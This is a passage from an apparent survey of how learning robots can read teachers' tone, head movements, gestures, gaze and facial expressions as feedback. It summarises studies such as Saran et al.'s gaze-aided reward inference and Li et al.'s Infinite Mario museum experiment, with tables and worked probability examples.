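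Saran and colleagues then trained programs to detect errors in the narrators' demonstrations. The table gives their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Input to the program | Box opening | Fruit cutting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Pitch, energy and timing, measured by software | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Video | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Emotion in the voice, labelled by a person | 0.89 | 0.80 |
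| Labelled emotion and video | 0.90 | 0.84 |

A robot would have to work from something like the second row, which is barely better than guessing. The human labels may also make the task look easier than it is. Annotators marked vocal emotion and errors together while watching the video, so they could have labelled a neutral "okay" as frustrated because they had just seen the knife fall. The programs were also trained and tested on different moments from the same people. The errors were mostly the teachers' own struggles with the arm, so the results do not show how people sound when a robot makes a mistake by itself.

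### When the words and the tone disagree

A system that uses tone only to scale the reward it assigns to words fails on sarcasm. If "great job" counts as praise and emphasis increases the reward, the most scathing "great job" gets the highest reward. A transcript doesn't help, because the words are the same whether the speaker is sincere or sarcastic.

Tone alone may not show whether praise is sincere either, so the robot also needs to know what just happened. Suppose a teacher says "good job" after 60 percent of good actions and, sarcastically, after 5 percent of bad ones. Their voice is flat in 80 percent of the sarcastic cases and 10 percent of the sincere ones. If good and bad actions are equally likely, the probability of a bad action given the words alone is 8 percent. A flat tone raises it to 40 percent, so the action was still more likely good, because sincere remarks are so much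 more common. If the robot estimates from its camera that there is an 80 percent chance the can went into the wrong bin, hearing the same flat "good job" lowers that chance only to 73 percent.

Recent models have made teachers' words much easier to use. When Saran's group ran Google's speech recogniser on their recordings, its word error rate was 37 percent for people doing the task themselves and 59 percent for people moving the robot's arm. By contrast, *EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that acts on free-form requests. Smart glasses record the person's speech, view and gaze, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a model that handles text and images, works out what the person wants. But the system first converts speech into text captions, which removes the tone. Other current models accept audio directly, so they have access to tone, but someone still has to check whether a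 given teacher's tone tracks the quality of the robot's actions.

### Nods and shakes

A nod is a repeated up-and-down rotation of the head, and a shake is a repeated rotation from side to side. Software can therefore detect them by their rhythm. It estimates the head's angles in every video frame, takes a window of a second or two, and subtracts the average angle so that someone who is simply looking down does not count as nodding. It then calculates how strongly the head is moving at each frequency *f*:

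P(*f*) = |Σ θ(*n*) · e^(−2πi*fn*/*r*)|²,

where θ(*n*) is the adjusted angle in frame *n* and *r* is the number of frames per second. Someone who nods twice a second produces a peak near 2 hertz in the up-and-down angle. A shake produces a similar peak in the side-to-side angle. Someone who glances down at the bins every four seconds produces slow movement at 0.25 hertz, which the software can ignore.

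A window of *T* seconds can separate frequencies about 1/*T* hertz apart, so a two-second window distinguishes rhythms more finely than a one-second window. But the arm may have started on another object in those two seconds, which makes it harder to tell what the nod was about. A single slow nod has no rhythm, so the software may miss it.

The simplest decoder scores a nod as +1 and a shake as −1. This fails when a nod means only "I'm following", as it often does in conversation, or when the teacher comes from a place such as Bulgaria, where people traditionally shake their heads to say yes. A safer design gives the strength of each movement to a decoder that learns from the teacher's own reactions. Candon told Robohub that her group could use game players' facial reactions, gaze and head orientation to predict "decently well" which robot behaviours they preferred, but that result does not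 show how much head orientation contributed.

### Hand gestures that evaluate

Some gestures have a conventional meaning that can replace a word, such as a thumbs up. In *Human Social Feedback for Efficient Interactive Reinforcement Agent Learning*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people use hand gestures, tracked by a motion sensor, to train TAMER agents to solve a maze and play Tetris. These agents did about as well as agents trained with key presses, and with much less feedback. Agents trained through facial expressions, which the software recognised less accurately, needed slightly more feedback than those trained with key presses. The gestures were deliberate, so they were more like key presses than spontaneous reactions. The learners were programs on a screen, not robots.

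People express the same reaction with different gestures. In Zhang, Burkanova and colleagues' *React to This! How Humans Challenge Interactive Agents using Nonverbal Behaviors* (2024), 20 people tested what animated characters could respond to, without teaching them anything. They showed disapproval by shaking their heads, wagging a finger, turning a thumb down or crossing their forearms in an X. A recogniser that detects only a thumbs down would miss the other three gestures. To show sadness, some people traced tears down their cheeks with their fingers, perhaps because they doubted that the character could read an ordinary sad face.

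### Hand gestures that direct

A pointing gesture picks out an object or a place, usually for the robot's next action, and doesn't evaluate what the robot has done. Lee and colleagues tested their robot on requests such as "give me this muffin", which it could understand only by noticing where the person was pointing or looking. Over 144 trials, it completed every part of the request 48.6 percent of the time, while systems that used only the words averaged below 7 percent. Because the researchers designed the tasks so that words would not be enough, the gap shows how much pointing can add to a vague request but is weaker evidence about requests in general.

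A speaker's voice can also direct a robot. Saunders, Lehmann and colleagues, in *Towards using prosody to scaffold lexical meaning in robots*, examined whether pitch, energy and word duration could reveal which words a speaker was stressing for a robot to learn. In Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues' *How people talk when teaching a robot*, people watched a robotic dinosaur choose toy buildings to knock down. They used an emotional tone when giving directions before the dinosaur acted, guidance once it had signalled its choice, and feedback afterwards.

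Suppose the arm has just dropped a can into the general waste, and the teacher points firmly at the recycling bin. If the decoder treats lively hand movements as approval, TAMER raises its rating of the wrong drop. If the decoder has learned that pointing tends to follow mistakes, TAMER lowers the rating, which is correct in this case, but the information about which bin to use is lost. The second decoder will also fail once the teacher starts pointing early to help, because it will lower the rating of whatever the arm did just before. A robot can also mistake feedback for an instruction, and might lower its gripper in response to a thumbs down.

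A robot can sometimes learn to follow gestures that nobody has defined for it. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) combined such gestures with a task reward and the teacher's evaluative feedback. If the teacher raises their left hand in several situations, and the reward and feedback favour moving left each time, the robot can link the gesture to that action and follow it in situations where it does not yet know what to do. In simulation and on a real robot, this sped up learning and reduced the number of teaching signals needed. The method requires the robot to know which signals are evaluations, because it uses them to learn what the unknown gestures mean.

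### Cues compared

| Cue | What the sensor needs | Usually evaluates or directs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch and loudness | A microphone close enough to separate the voice from motor noise | Either | Joy and anger sound alike; mild disapproval goes undetected |
| Pauses and speaking rate | Accurate start and end times for speech | Neither reliably | People also pause to concentrate |
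| Laughter | A microphone, and preferably a view of the face | Evaluates | The person may be amused by a mistake |
| Calling the robot's name | A microphone and speech recognition | Directs | The pitch can resemble praise |
| Nod or shake | Head angles tracked over a second or two | Evaluates | A nod may mean only "I'm listening"; meanings differ between cultures |
| Thumbs up or down, wagging finger, crossed forearms | A clear view of the hands and arms | Evaluates | People choose different gestures, and their hands may be full |
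| Pointing | A view of both the hand and the possible targets | Directs | The decoder credits or blames the previous action |
| A teacher's own invented gesture | A view of the hands, plus feedback the robot already understands | Directs | The teacher uses it inconsistently |

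## What a teacher's gaze adds

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, and at the place where an action will end before their hand gets there. At the sorting table, a teacher's eyes may settle on the recycling bin before the arm has let go of the can. Such a look seldom shows whether the teacher approves, because they could be looking at the bin either because the can is heading there or because it should be. A robot can use gaze mostly to learn which object, place or moment matters, and this is most useful when the teacher is demonstrating the task themselves.

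A single demonstration often fits several reward functions. Suppose a teacher sets a cup down between a plate and a bowl. The teacher may want cups to the left of the plate or to the right of the bowl. Both rules fit this placement, but the robot needs to know which one the teacher meant once the plate and the bowl are at opposite ends of the table. If the teacher kept looking at the plate, the plate rule is more likely.

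### Where people look while demonstrating

In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) studied this puzzle in an experiment. Twenty people, half of whom had operated a robot arm before, wore eye-tracking glasses while they demonstrated two tasks in two ways. In *kinesthetic teaching*, they moved the robot's arm by hand and saved positions along the way, called keyframes. This took two to seven minutes. In a *video demonstration*, they did the task with their own hands in front of the robot's camera, which took at most about 25 seconds.

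One task was to pour pasta from a green cup into a red bowl and from a yellow cup into a blue bowl. The other was to put a ladle down on a table that held a red plate, a yellow bowl and two cups. The researchers told people once to put the ladle to the left of the plate and once to the right of the bowl. Both instructions meant the gap between the plate and the bowl, which stood next to each other. Because of problems with the eye tracker, only 16 people had usable data for each task.

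Eye movements consist mainly of *fixations*, when the eyes rest on one spot for perhaps 100 to 500 milliseconds, and *saccades*, the quick jumps in between. A program removed the saccades and used colour to identify the object at the centre of each fixation.

People mostly looked at objects that mattered for the task. In the video demonstrations of pouring, they looked at the object involved in the current action, such as the cup they were grasping, at least 70 percent of the time for novices and 75 percent for people with robot experience. Kinesthetic teaching produced messier data because people kept glancing at the robot's gripper. These demonstrations had 12 times as many gaze switches between objects, but they also lasted far longer.

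In the ladle task, people looked longer at whichever object the instruction mentioned, the plate or the bowl. The difference was statistically significant in the video demonstrations and among novices who moved the arm. So gaze differed between two intentions that led to the same result. But the participants had just heard the word "plate" or "bowl", which may have drawn their eyes to that object. A teacher acting on an unstated preference might look around differently.

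Gaze also gave a weak sign of when one step ended and the next began. Saran and colleagues compared the object people looked at most in the three seconds before a keyframe with the one they looked at most in the three seconds after. Among experienced users, the object changed at 28 percent of the keyframes that separated two steps and at 16 percent of the others. Among novices, the figures were 25 and 19 percent.

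### Using gaze to recognise the steps of a task

A robot can learn a long task more easily if it first divides the task into steps. Saran and colleagues trained neural networks to label each frame from the glasses' camera with the step in progress, such as reaching, grasping or pouring. Each network processes the image, takes in the two coordinates of the person's gaze just before its last layer, and then outputs the label. The table gives the percentage of frames that two different networks labelled correctly.

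| Demonstration | Network | Without gaze | With gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | Non-local | 86.95 | 87.63 |
| Video | Compact generalized non-local | 82.42 | 88.88 |
| Kinesthetic | Non-local | 61.95 | 62.71 |
| Kinesthetic | Compact generalized non-local | 63.00 | 64.11 |

The researchers report a gain of "up to 6%", which refers to the second row, where adding gaze raised the network's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. The other gains were about one point or less. The network that gained most was the weaker of the two on video before gaze was added, so the best result with gaze is less than two points above the best result without it.

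### Using gaze to infer the reward function

Saran and colleagues got the stronger result by adding gaze to *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* for the ladle task. This method infers which reward functions would explain a demonstration.

1. Write down candidate reward functions. Each object *i* has five points *c*ᵢⱼ, one at its centre and four around it, and each point has a weight *w*ᵢⱼ. The reward for putting the ladle at position *x* is *R*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ · exp(−‖*x* − *c*ᵢⱼ‖² / σᵢ²), so it is highest near the points with large weights.
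2. Score each candidate by how well it explains the demonstration *D*. The method assumes that the person chooses action *a* in state *s* with a probability proportional to exp(*c* · *Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* is the return to expect from that action if they act as well as possible afterwards. A larger *c* means more trust in the demonstrator.
3. Score each candidate by how well it fits the gaze data *G*. For every pair of objects, check whether the person looked longer at object *i* than at object *j* while the candidate gives *i* the smaller total weight. If so, subtract *f*ᵢ/*f*ⱼ, the ratio of the two looking times.
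4. Combine the scores, P(*R* | *D*, *G*) ∝ P(*D* | *R*) · P(*R* | *G*), and pick the most probable reward function.
5. Search for the position with the highest reward under that function, and put the ladle there.

The formula for the gaze score gives zero or a negative number, so the score cannot be a probability. The formula works if one treats the score as the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant.

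On that reading, take the cup between the plate and the bowl. One candidate puts all the weight on the plate and the other puts it all on the bowl. Both explain the demonstration equally well, so without gaze each has a probability of 50 percent. The person looked at the plate for 1.2 seconds and at the bowl for 0.6 seconds. The plate rule agrees with their gaze and loses nothing. The bowl rule gives less weight to the object they looked at longer, so it loses 1.2/0.6 = 2. Then

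P(plate rule | gaze) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88.

If they had looked at the plate three times as long as at the bowl, the probability would be 95 percent. But the formula is too sensitive to small differences. Looking at the plate for 0.91 seconds and the bowl for 0.90 would raise the probability of the plate rule from 50 to 73 percent. A designer could avoid this by measuring how often this person looks longer at the plate when they mean the plate, and how often they do so when they mean the bowl, then using the ratio of those frequencies, as with the frown.

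Saran and colleagues tested the inferred reward functions on 100 simulated arrangements of the plate and the bowl. They measured the *policy loss*, which is how much less reward the robot earns under the correct reward function when it follows what it learned instead of the best policy.

| Demonstrations | Bowl rule, without → with gaze | Plate rule, without → with gaze | Average reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
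| 5 video | 0.678 → 0.046 | 0.036 → 0.021 | 67.4% |
| 5 kinesthetic | 0.619 → 0.329 | 0.081 → 0.032 | 53.7% |
| 1 video | 0.486 → 0.098 | 0.184 → 0.120 | 57.3% |
| 1 kinesthetic | 0.073 → 0.043 | 0.666 → 0.225 | 53.6% |

The reported gain of "up to 67%" is the average of a 93 percent fall in loss for the bowl rule and a 42 percent fall for the plate rule, both compared with the same method without gaze. It is not a 67 percent rise in the robot's success rate. Without gaze, the robot usually did well under one instruction and badly under the other, as it would if it had settled on one rule and applied it to both. Gaze helped most where that rule was wrong. The researchers chose these demonstrations for their ambiguity, so gaze would probably add less to a demonstration that already made the goal clear.

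### How the demonstration device changes gaze

People now often record demonstrations with equipment that imitates a robot's body or its cameras, so that the recordings resemble what the robot will experience. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) examined how this equipment affects demonstrators' gaze. Sixteen people picked up a fork or a spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. Half did this with their bare hands, with a hand-held robot gripper, with a "leader" robot arm that they moved directly, and with a leader arm whose movements a second "follower" arm copied at a distance. The others always used their bare hands, but sometimes wore a headset that showed the scene from their own viewpoint or from above.

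For each attempt, the researchers calculated whether the person's gaze was closer on average to the task object (the item to pick up, then the place to put it) or to the hand or gripper. With the leader and follower arms, gaze was closer to the task object in significantly fewer attempts than with bare hands. People probably watched the follower's gripper because they could not feel where it was. The view from above also drew gaze towards the hand, compared with the headset view from the person's own position. Asking people to look at the task objects partly reversed these shifts but increased the workload that headset users reported.

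Ishida and colleagues then tested whether this matters to a robot that learns by imitation. For each device, they trained a program on its gaze recordings to predict where a person would look. They applied each program to the same set of demonstrations from the leader and follower arms. During training, they covered the parts of each image far from the predicted gaze with random patterns, so that the policy would learn to ignore those parts. The table gives the percentage of 16 trials in which the robot picked up the fork or put it in the cup, with and without unfamiliar objects on the table.

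| Source of gaze data | Pick | Place | Pick, unfamiliar objects | Place, unfamiliar objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44 | 94 | 19 | 38 |
| Bare hands | 75 | 100 | 69 | 81 |
| Hand-held gripper | 75 | 31 | 75 | 19 |
| Leader arm | 38 | 63 | 31 | 50 |
| Leader and follower arms | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 |

Gaze from bare-handed demonstrations helped in every column, while gaze from the leader and follower arms made the robot perform much worse than it did without gaze. Ishida and colleagues suggest that looks at the gripper add little because the robot's joint sensors already give the gripper's position, and that gaze divided among several things is harder to predict. The training method may also have hurt performance, because if the predicted gaze falls on the gripper while the fork is some way off, the random patterns cover the fork. The experiment used a single task, but a drop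 from 7 successful picks in 16 to none is hard to attribute to chance.

### Gaze as a training signal

A gentler method is to use gaze as a hint about which parts of an image matter. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Twenty operators demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times each, giving 12,000 demonstrations in total. They controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze point on the image 300 times a second. The robot's policy uses three cameras, but the operators saw only one view at a time, so a program estimated the matching point in the other two.

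The researchers divided each image into patches. Let *G*ⱼ be the share of the operator's gaze that falls on patch *j*, and *S*ⱼ the share of the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives that patch when it interprets the instruction. They added the following penalty to the usual training objective:

λ Σ *G*ⱼ · log(*G*ⱼ / *S*ⱼ).

The penalty is zero when the model's attention matches the operator's gaze and grows when the model puts too little attention on patches the operator looked at. After training, the robot works from its cameras and the instruction, without an eye tracker.

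Average success on 18 real tasks, with 100 trials each, rose from 48.1 to 58.6 percent. The benefit depended on keeping the penalty small. On six of the tasks, λ = 0.001 raised average success from 59.5 to 73.5 percent, but λ = 0.01 gave 58.0 percent and λ = 10 gave 38.0 percent.

More than half of this improvement was possible without recording anyone's gaze. Pani and colleagues also trained the model on the output of a program that predicts which parts of an image attract people's gaze, and average success on the same six tasks was 67.2 percent. Training the model to attend to the centre of the image, or to every patch equally, made it perform worse than giving its attention no guidance.

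The operators in this study controlled a distant robot through a screen, a setup similar to the one in which Ishida and colleagues found gaze least useful. The results may differ because the teams used gaze differently. A small penalty leaves the whole image visible, so the model can still find the fork when the operator is watching the gripper. Pani and colleagues also had far more demonstrations and started from a model that had already been trained extensively. Neither team tested the other's method, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

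### Gaze as a live command

A robot can also use gaze while it works, to find out what the person wants next. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user wears smart glasses that track their eyes, looks at an object and says a keyword. Software finds the object's outline in the glasses' view, matches it to an object in the robot's view, and draws a contour around that object in the image the policy receives. If the task depends on where to grasp, the software also marks the part of the object the user looked at. The robot then follows an instruction such as "handover the outlined object".

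Across 15 tasks with 50 trials each, the robot succeeded 83.5 percent of the time. The best of three comparison systems, which received detailed verbal descriptions of the target, succeeded 41.5 percent of the time. When the user changed their mind after the robot had started moving, the robot switched to the new target in 14 of 30 trials, while two of the comparison systems did so in 4 and 5.

The researchers did not track the demonstrators' eyes for training, but had the target objects marked on the recorded demonstrations afterwards, so none of this success comes from learning from a teacher's gaze. The robot uses gaze only when someone operates it. The keyword then makes gaze a deliberate cue and removes much of the ambiguity, because the robot ignores every look except the one at the moment of the keyword.

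EDITH, the robot that Lee and colleagues built to follow pointing and gaze, has no such keyword, so it has to work out which look goes with which request. When people ask for several things in a row, their eyes run ahead of their speech. By the time they say "this muffin", they may already be looking at the next item, so choosing whatever they are looking at when they say "this" often fails. EDITH's model instead goes through a video of the person's view, with gaze and speech marked on it, and picks the frame that best shows what the person meant.

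Lee and colleagues compared the two methods when people kept checking their phones while ordering muffins. The fixed rule's success rate fell from 22.9 to 12.5 percent, while EDITH did no worse than before. EDITH's most common mistake was still picking a frame slightly before or after the right one when requests came in quick succession.

A robot that directly follows every look also affects where the person looks, because people look at things that move. *I Can See Your Aim* (2018) tested a handheld robot whose tip moved to wherever the user was looking. The moving tip attracted the user's gaze, which made the tip move again, and people performed worse and reported a higher workload than when they did the job by hand. When the robot combined gaze with information about the task, people performed better than by hand and with less effort.

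### Gaze while the teacher watches the robot

Researchers have studied where teachers look while demonstrating a task much more than where they look while the robot tries it, which is when they would be giving feedback. GazeAct alone contains 12,000 demonstrations with precise eye tracking. By contrast, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) studied 11 people in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, and two coders judged from video when someone glanced away.

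The participants taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, one limb at a time, and then watched it perform. The researchers had programmed it to make an obvious mistake. Participants did not know the study was about their reactions, so their cues were spontaneous. They glanced away an average of 0.42 times while the robot got a limb wrong and 0.24 times while it got one right. If these averages behaved like probabilities, one glance away would raise the estimated chance that the robot had made a mistake from 50 to about 64 percent. A frown, with averages of 0.53 and 0.21, would raise it to about 72 percent.

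Even that modest difference may be partly an artefact, because some of the robot's mistakes were extra movements, which gave people more time to look away. The sample was also too small for a meaningful statistical test. Hayes and colleagues noticed that some participants paid less attention after the robot had made a mistake, and one of them looked away throughout a correct attempt. Another participant watched more closely when the robot retried a limb that it had previously got wrong.

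Most other evidence about gaze and robot errors comes from people who were working with a robot rather than teaching it. In *Gazing at Failure* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025), 27 people took turns with a robot to solve tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fit together to form a picture. The robot sometimes froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, or put a piece in the wrong place before correcting itself. When it froze, people moved their gaze around more and looked at the robot more. When it misplaced a piece, their gaze moved between the robot, the pieces and the puzzle in a more predictable pattern, especially late in the puzzle.

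The collaborators tended to look at a robot that had frozen, while the dance teachers tended to look away from one that was making a mistake. The difference makes sense, since the collaborators could not take their turn until the robot had finished, and the teachers only had to wait for the dance to end. A decoder trained on collaborators could therefore read teachers' gaze backwards, taking a look away to mean that nothing is wrong.

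In *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (2025), Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal trained programs to detect the failures using 26 people's recordings from the puzzles, and tested each program on a person whose data was not used to train it. When someone had already marked the start of a failure, the programs used its first five seconds and were right about 90 percent of the time for freezes and 80 percent for misplaced pieces. When the programs had to check short stretches of gaze continuously, as they would on a working robot, the most accurate one was right about 60 percent of the time. Gaze is also less necessary for detecting freezes, because a robot can tell from its own joints that it has stopped moving.

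Where on the robot a person looks is no easier to interpret. A teacher may stare at the gripper because they expect it to drop the can, but people who controlled a distant arm also watched its gripper to see what it was doing. A teacher may also look at the robot's face to see where it is looking. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) programmed a robot to look at the bin where it expected the teacher to put the next object, so that the teacher could see what it had learned. Some participants who did not know this thought the robot was merely acknowledging them. Those who knew had a good reason to watch its head, whatever they thought of its progress.

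## What to tell the teacher: spontaneous and deliberate cues

What people know about a robot changes how they behave in front of it. Someone who knows that it reads facial expressions has a reason to make them deliberately. So before switching on the camera, the designer of the sorting arm has to decide what to tell the person at the table.

The designer could choose not to tell teachers that the robot learns from their reactions. Teachers then react spontaneously and without effort, like the dance teachers in the study by Hayes and colleagues. But spontaneous cues can be faint or absent, and the designer uses a recording in a way the teacher never agreed to, unless the designer explains afterwards and asks permission.

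Designers can ask for consent first by telling people that a camera will record their reactions, without saying what the recording is for. Cui and colleagues did this with the observers in the EMPATHIC study. People then have no reason to perform for the robot, though they may still control their expressions for whoever will watch the video.

The designer can instead ask people to teach with their faces. People can then make bigger expressions, time them to the robot's actions, and agree with the designer on what a smile means. But the cues then take effort, which removes much of their advantage over buttons. When Li and colleagues asked people to teach this way for 15 minutes, they allowed no practice because they worried that people would get tired of making expressions.

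### The Infinite Mario experiment

Li and colleagues measured the effect of asking people to use facial expressions when they already know a camera is filming them. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained TAMER agents to play Infinite Mario. The visitors pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Up to four people at a time, usually relatives or friends, trained separate agents in the same room, at tables that faced away from each other. Each person had a camera in front of their face and had signed a consent form, or had a parent's consent if they were under 18.

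The researchers randomly assigned trainers to four conditions. In two conditions, they told the trainers that happy and sad faces would count as positive and negative reward, and asked them to make the matching face whenever they pressed a key. In fact, the agents learned only from the keys, because software could not read faces reliably enough in real time. In one of these two conditions and one of the other two, the screen also showed a leaderboard with the first name, score and rank of everyone in the group.

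The researchers excluded 63 people, mostly because they had misunderstood the instructions, given random feedback or interrupted their relatives. This left 498 trainers. The researchers extracted the video from one second before each key press to one second after, which gave them about 207,000 clips. A neural network predicted from each clip which key the person had pressed. The researchers always tested it on people whose clips were not in its training data. The table shows the percentage of presses it predicted correctly.

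| Condition | Trainers | "Good" presses | "Bad" presses | All presses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keys only (control) | 109 | 62 | 69 | 66 |
| Told to use their faces | 100 | 65 | 73 | 70 |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 75 | 70 | 73 |
| Told to use their faces, with leaderboard | 154 | 79 | 75 | 78 |

Random guessing scored 50 or 51 percent. Telling people to use their faces raised accuracy by four percentage points without the leaderboard and five with it, while the leaderboard raised accuracy by seven or eight. So faces became easier to read when people competed with relatives than when they were asked to teach with their expressions. On its own, the leaderboard improved accuracy almost entirely on "good" presses, perhaps because people who were competing looked more pleased when Mario did well.

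These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. Li and colleagues report a significance test against random guessing but none between the conditions. The proportions of good and bad guesses in their random baseline differ by condition, which suggests that they trained a separate network for each one. If so, the condition with the most trainers also had the most training data, which could explain part of its lead.

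Even the control result is useful, because a robot can combine several weak cues. In that condition, the network predicted "good" for 62 percent of good presses and 31 percent of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. With both the request and the leaderboard, the figures were 79 and 25 percent, a ratio of about 3.2. Two independent "good" predictions from the control condition would have a combined ratio of 4, making them stronger evidence than one from the other condition. But the network's errors on one person probably aren't independent. If someone smiles when annoyed, the network may make the same mistake every time.

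### How the faces changed

To measure how people's expressions changed, Li and colleagues tracked how much 512 points on each face moved around the time of a key press. They left out 31 people who covered their faces, talked or chewed gum, all of which a robot would have to handle in ordinary use.

People asked to use their faces moved their mouths more than the control group. When there was a leaderboard, being asked also increased movement in the upper cheeks and forehead. The leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face. The researchers conclude that people exaggerate their expressions when they believe the agent uses them, and that competition makes faces more expressive.

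The size of these effects is hard to judge because the researchers chose the two-second window partly for its large differences between conditions, which were greatest at that length. The extra movement also may not be a reaction to Mario. A trainer might smile after overtaking their brother on the leaderboard, for example. In this game, beating a brother and playing well usually go together, so the network could still predict the key. At the sorting table, a smile at a brother would be unrelated to where the can went.

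### Training an agent on predicted feedback

To simulate learning from these predictions, Li and colleagues replaced every key press in a trainer's recording with the one the network had predicted from the trainer's face, then trained a new agent on the result. They compared this agent with others trained on random presses and on two versions of the trainer's real presses. In the full version, TAMER divides each press among recent actions and adds up each action's shares, so an action can receive a strong or weak score. The simplified version keeps only whether the feedback was good or bad, which is what the network would provide if it were always right.

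The researchers saved each agent's policy every 200 time steps and tested it in 20 games. In three of the conditions, agents trained on predicted feedback did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, where trainers had both the request and the leaderboard, agents trained on predicted feedback reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 for agents trained on perfectly predicted feedback. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points.

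The conditions had different trainers, who may have taught differently, so the results do not establish that a decoder becomes useful somewhere between 73 and 78 percent accuracy. The researchers could test the effect of accuracy directly by taking one set of recordings, reversing a fixed share of the real presses, and seeing how the agents' scores changed.

Perfect predictions would not have solved the problem either. Scores rose early in training and then fell, because trainers who had taught Mario to run to the right moved on to behaviours such as picking up mushrooms, which earn no points. Agents trained on the full feedback recovered, but agents trained only on whether it was good or bad did not. Li and colleagues suggest that a decoder might do better if it also estimated the strength of the feedback. The drop also shows a problem with judging agents by the game's score, since an agent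 could score badly because it had learned what its trainer wanted.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that an agent can learn solely from feedback predicted from faces is too strong, because key presses still determined which moments the network analyzed. A robot with only a camera would also have to identify which two seconds of a 15-minute recording contained feedback.

### What the experiment cannot show

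The trainers who made faces for the agent never saw it learn from their expressions. In a working system, they would notice whether their smiles had any effect, and someone whose smile seemed to make no difference might exaggerate more or stop trying.

A camera faced every trainer in all four conditions, so the control condition also doesn't show how people react when they think nobody is watching. The camera could have made people more expressive or more guarded in every condition, and comparing the conditions would not reveal that effect.

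The analysis is also limited to moments around a key press. A trainer who presses a key has already decided to judge the agent, and their face may be easier to read then than when they are just watching. Trainers pressed keys far less often later in the session, when a robot would most need another source of feedback. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to find out whether faces are useful when the trainer presses nothing.

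Researchers could get closer to how people react when they don't know they are being watched by hiding the camera and asking for permission afterwards, but they would be filming people who had not agreed to it. They could instead get consent first, leave a visible camera running for weeks, and compare early recordings with those made after people have stopped noticing it.

### Posed faces and imagined audiences

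Deliberate expressions differ from spontaneous ones in more than size. The brain produces them through partly separate pathways. After certain kinds of brain damage, some people cannot smile on request but still smile at a joke, while others have the opposite problem. Posed expressions can also involve different movements, as when people recorded by Hoque and colleagues acted frustrated without smiling. Cui and colleagues add that many natural reactions are slight movements lasting less than half a second, which software trained on exaggerated or acted faces may miss.

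A decoder therefore needs to know which kind of cue it is getting. Take the person who spontaneously frowns after 30 percent of the arm's bad actions and 10 percent of its good ones. Suppose that when they are asked to teach with their face, they frown after 80 percent of bad actions and 5 percent of good ones. If half the arm's actions are bad, then

P(bad | deliberate frown) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94,

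compared with 0.75 for a spontaneous frown. The absence of a frown also becomes more informative:

P(bad | no deliberate frown) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 0.17,

compared with about 0.44 when the person is reacting spontaneously. This is a problem if the person gets tired of making faces and goes back to reacting spontaneously. A decoder that still expects deliberate frowns will treat their neutral face as approval, and the arm will become more confident in its mistakes.

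An audience can change people's facial expressions even when nobody has asked them to perform, and Fridlund's experiment suggests that people only have to believe the audience is there. A camera could have a similar effect if the person imagines someone watching the recording. If people follow display rules by smiling more and hiding their scowls for an audience, a smile on camera gives the robot less information than a smile in private, and a frown may give it more. The museum experiment can't show how large this effect is, because every trainer had a camera in the room, and usually relatives too.

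### Teachers who test or mislead the robot

People may also make faces to find out what a machine can do. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to test six animated characters physically, emotionally and socially. The characters (a robot, a human, a penguin, a pufferfish, a banana and a toilet) appeared on a large screen, and participants spent a minute with each. The researchers said the characters were autonomous, but a person was secretly controlling them.

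Participants started 1,111 interactions, and annotators classified 162 of these as emotional. The most common emotional behaviours were smiles and frowns, which a decoder could easily mistake for praise and blame. Some people frowned while pretending to attack a character. One participant held their hoodie in front of the robot character to block its view.

The study doesn't show how often people would do this unprompted. In a pilot, the researchers told five other people only that they could do whatever they wanted, and the participants reported little motivation to start anything. They still frowned when a character responded unexpectedly and smiled when it amused them. These reactions are closer to the spontaneous feedback that a robot could use.

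Participants sometimes copied the characters without realising it. One man said he had touched his hair to test whether the human character could do the same, but the video showed that the character had touched hers first. Similarly, if a robot smiles at its teacher and the teacher smiles back, the robot may count the teacher's smile as praise for whatever it was doing. A designer could reduce this risk by making the robot ignore smiles that closely follow its own.

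A teacher who knows how the robot uses their face can also mislead it on purpose. A bored visitor might smile at every dropped can to see what happens, and a worker who doesn't want the arm to take over a job might frown whenever it tries. The robot can partly protect itself by comparing people's cues with outcomes it can measure. If the visitor smiles just as often when a can lands on the floor as when it lands in a bin, their smile has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the robot should stop learning from it. This won't catch someone who consistently smiles when cans go into the general waste, because the robot can't tell from their face whether they really want the cans there.

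### Consent and the duty to inform

Researchers who mislead participants or withhold a study's purpose usually explain this afterwards. Zhang and colleagues told participants at the end that a person had controlled the characters, and asked whether they wanted to change their consent to releasing their data. Li and colleagues also debriefed their museum visitors.

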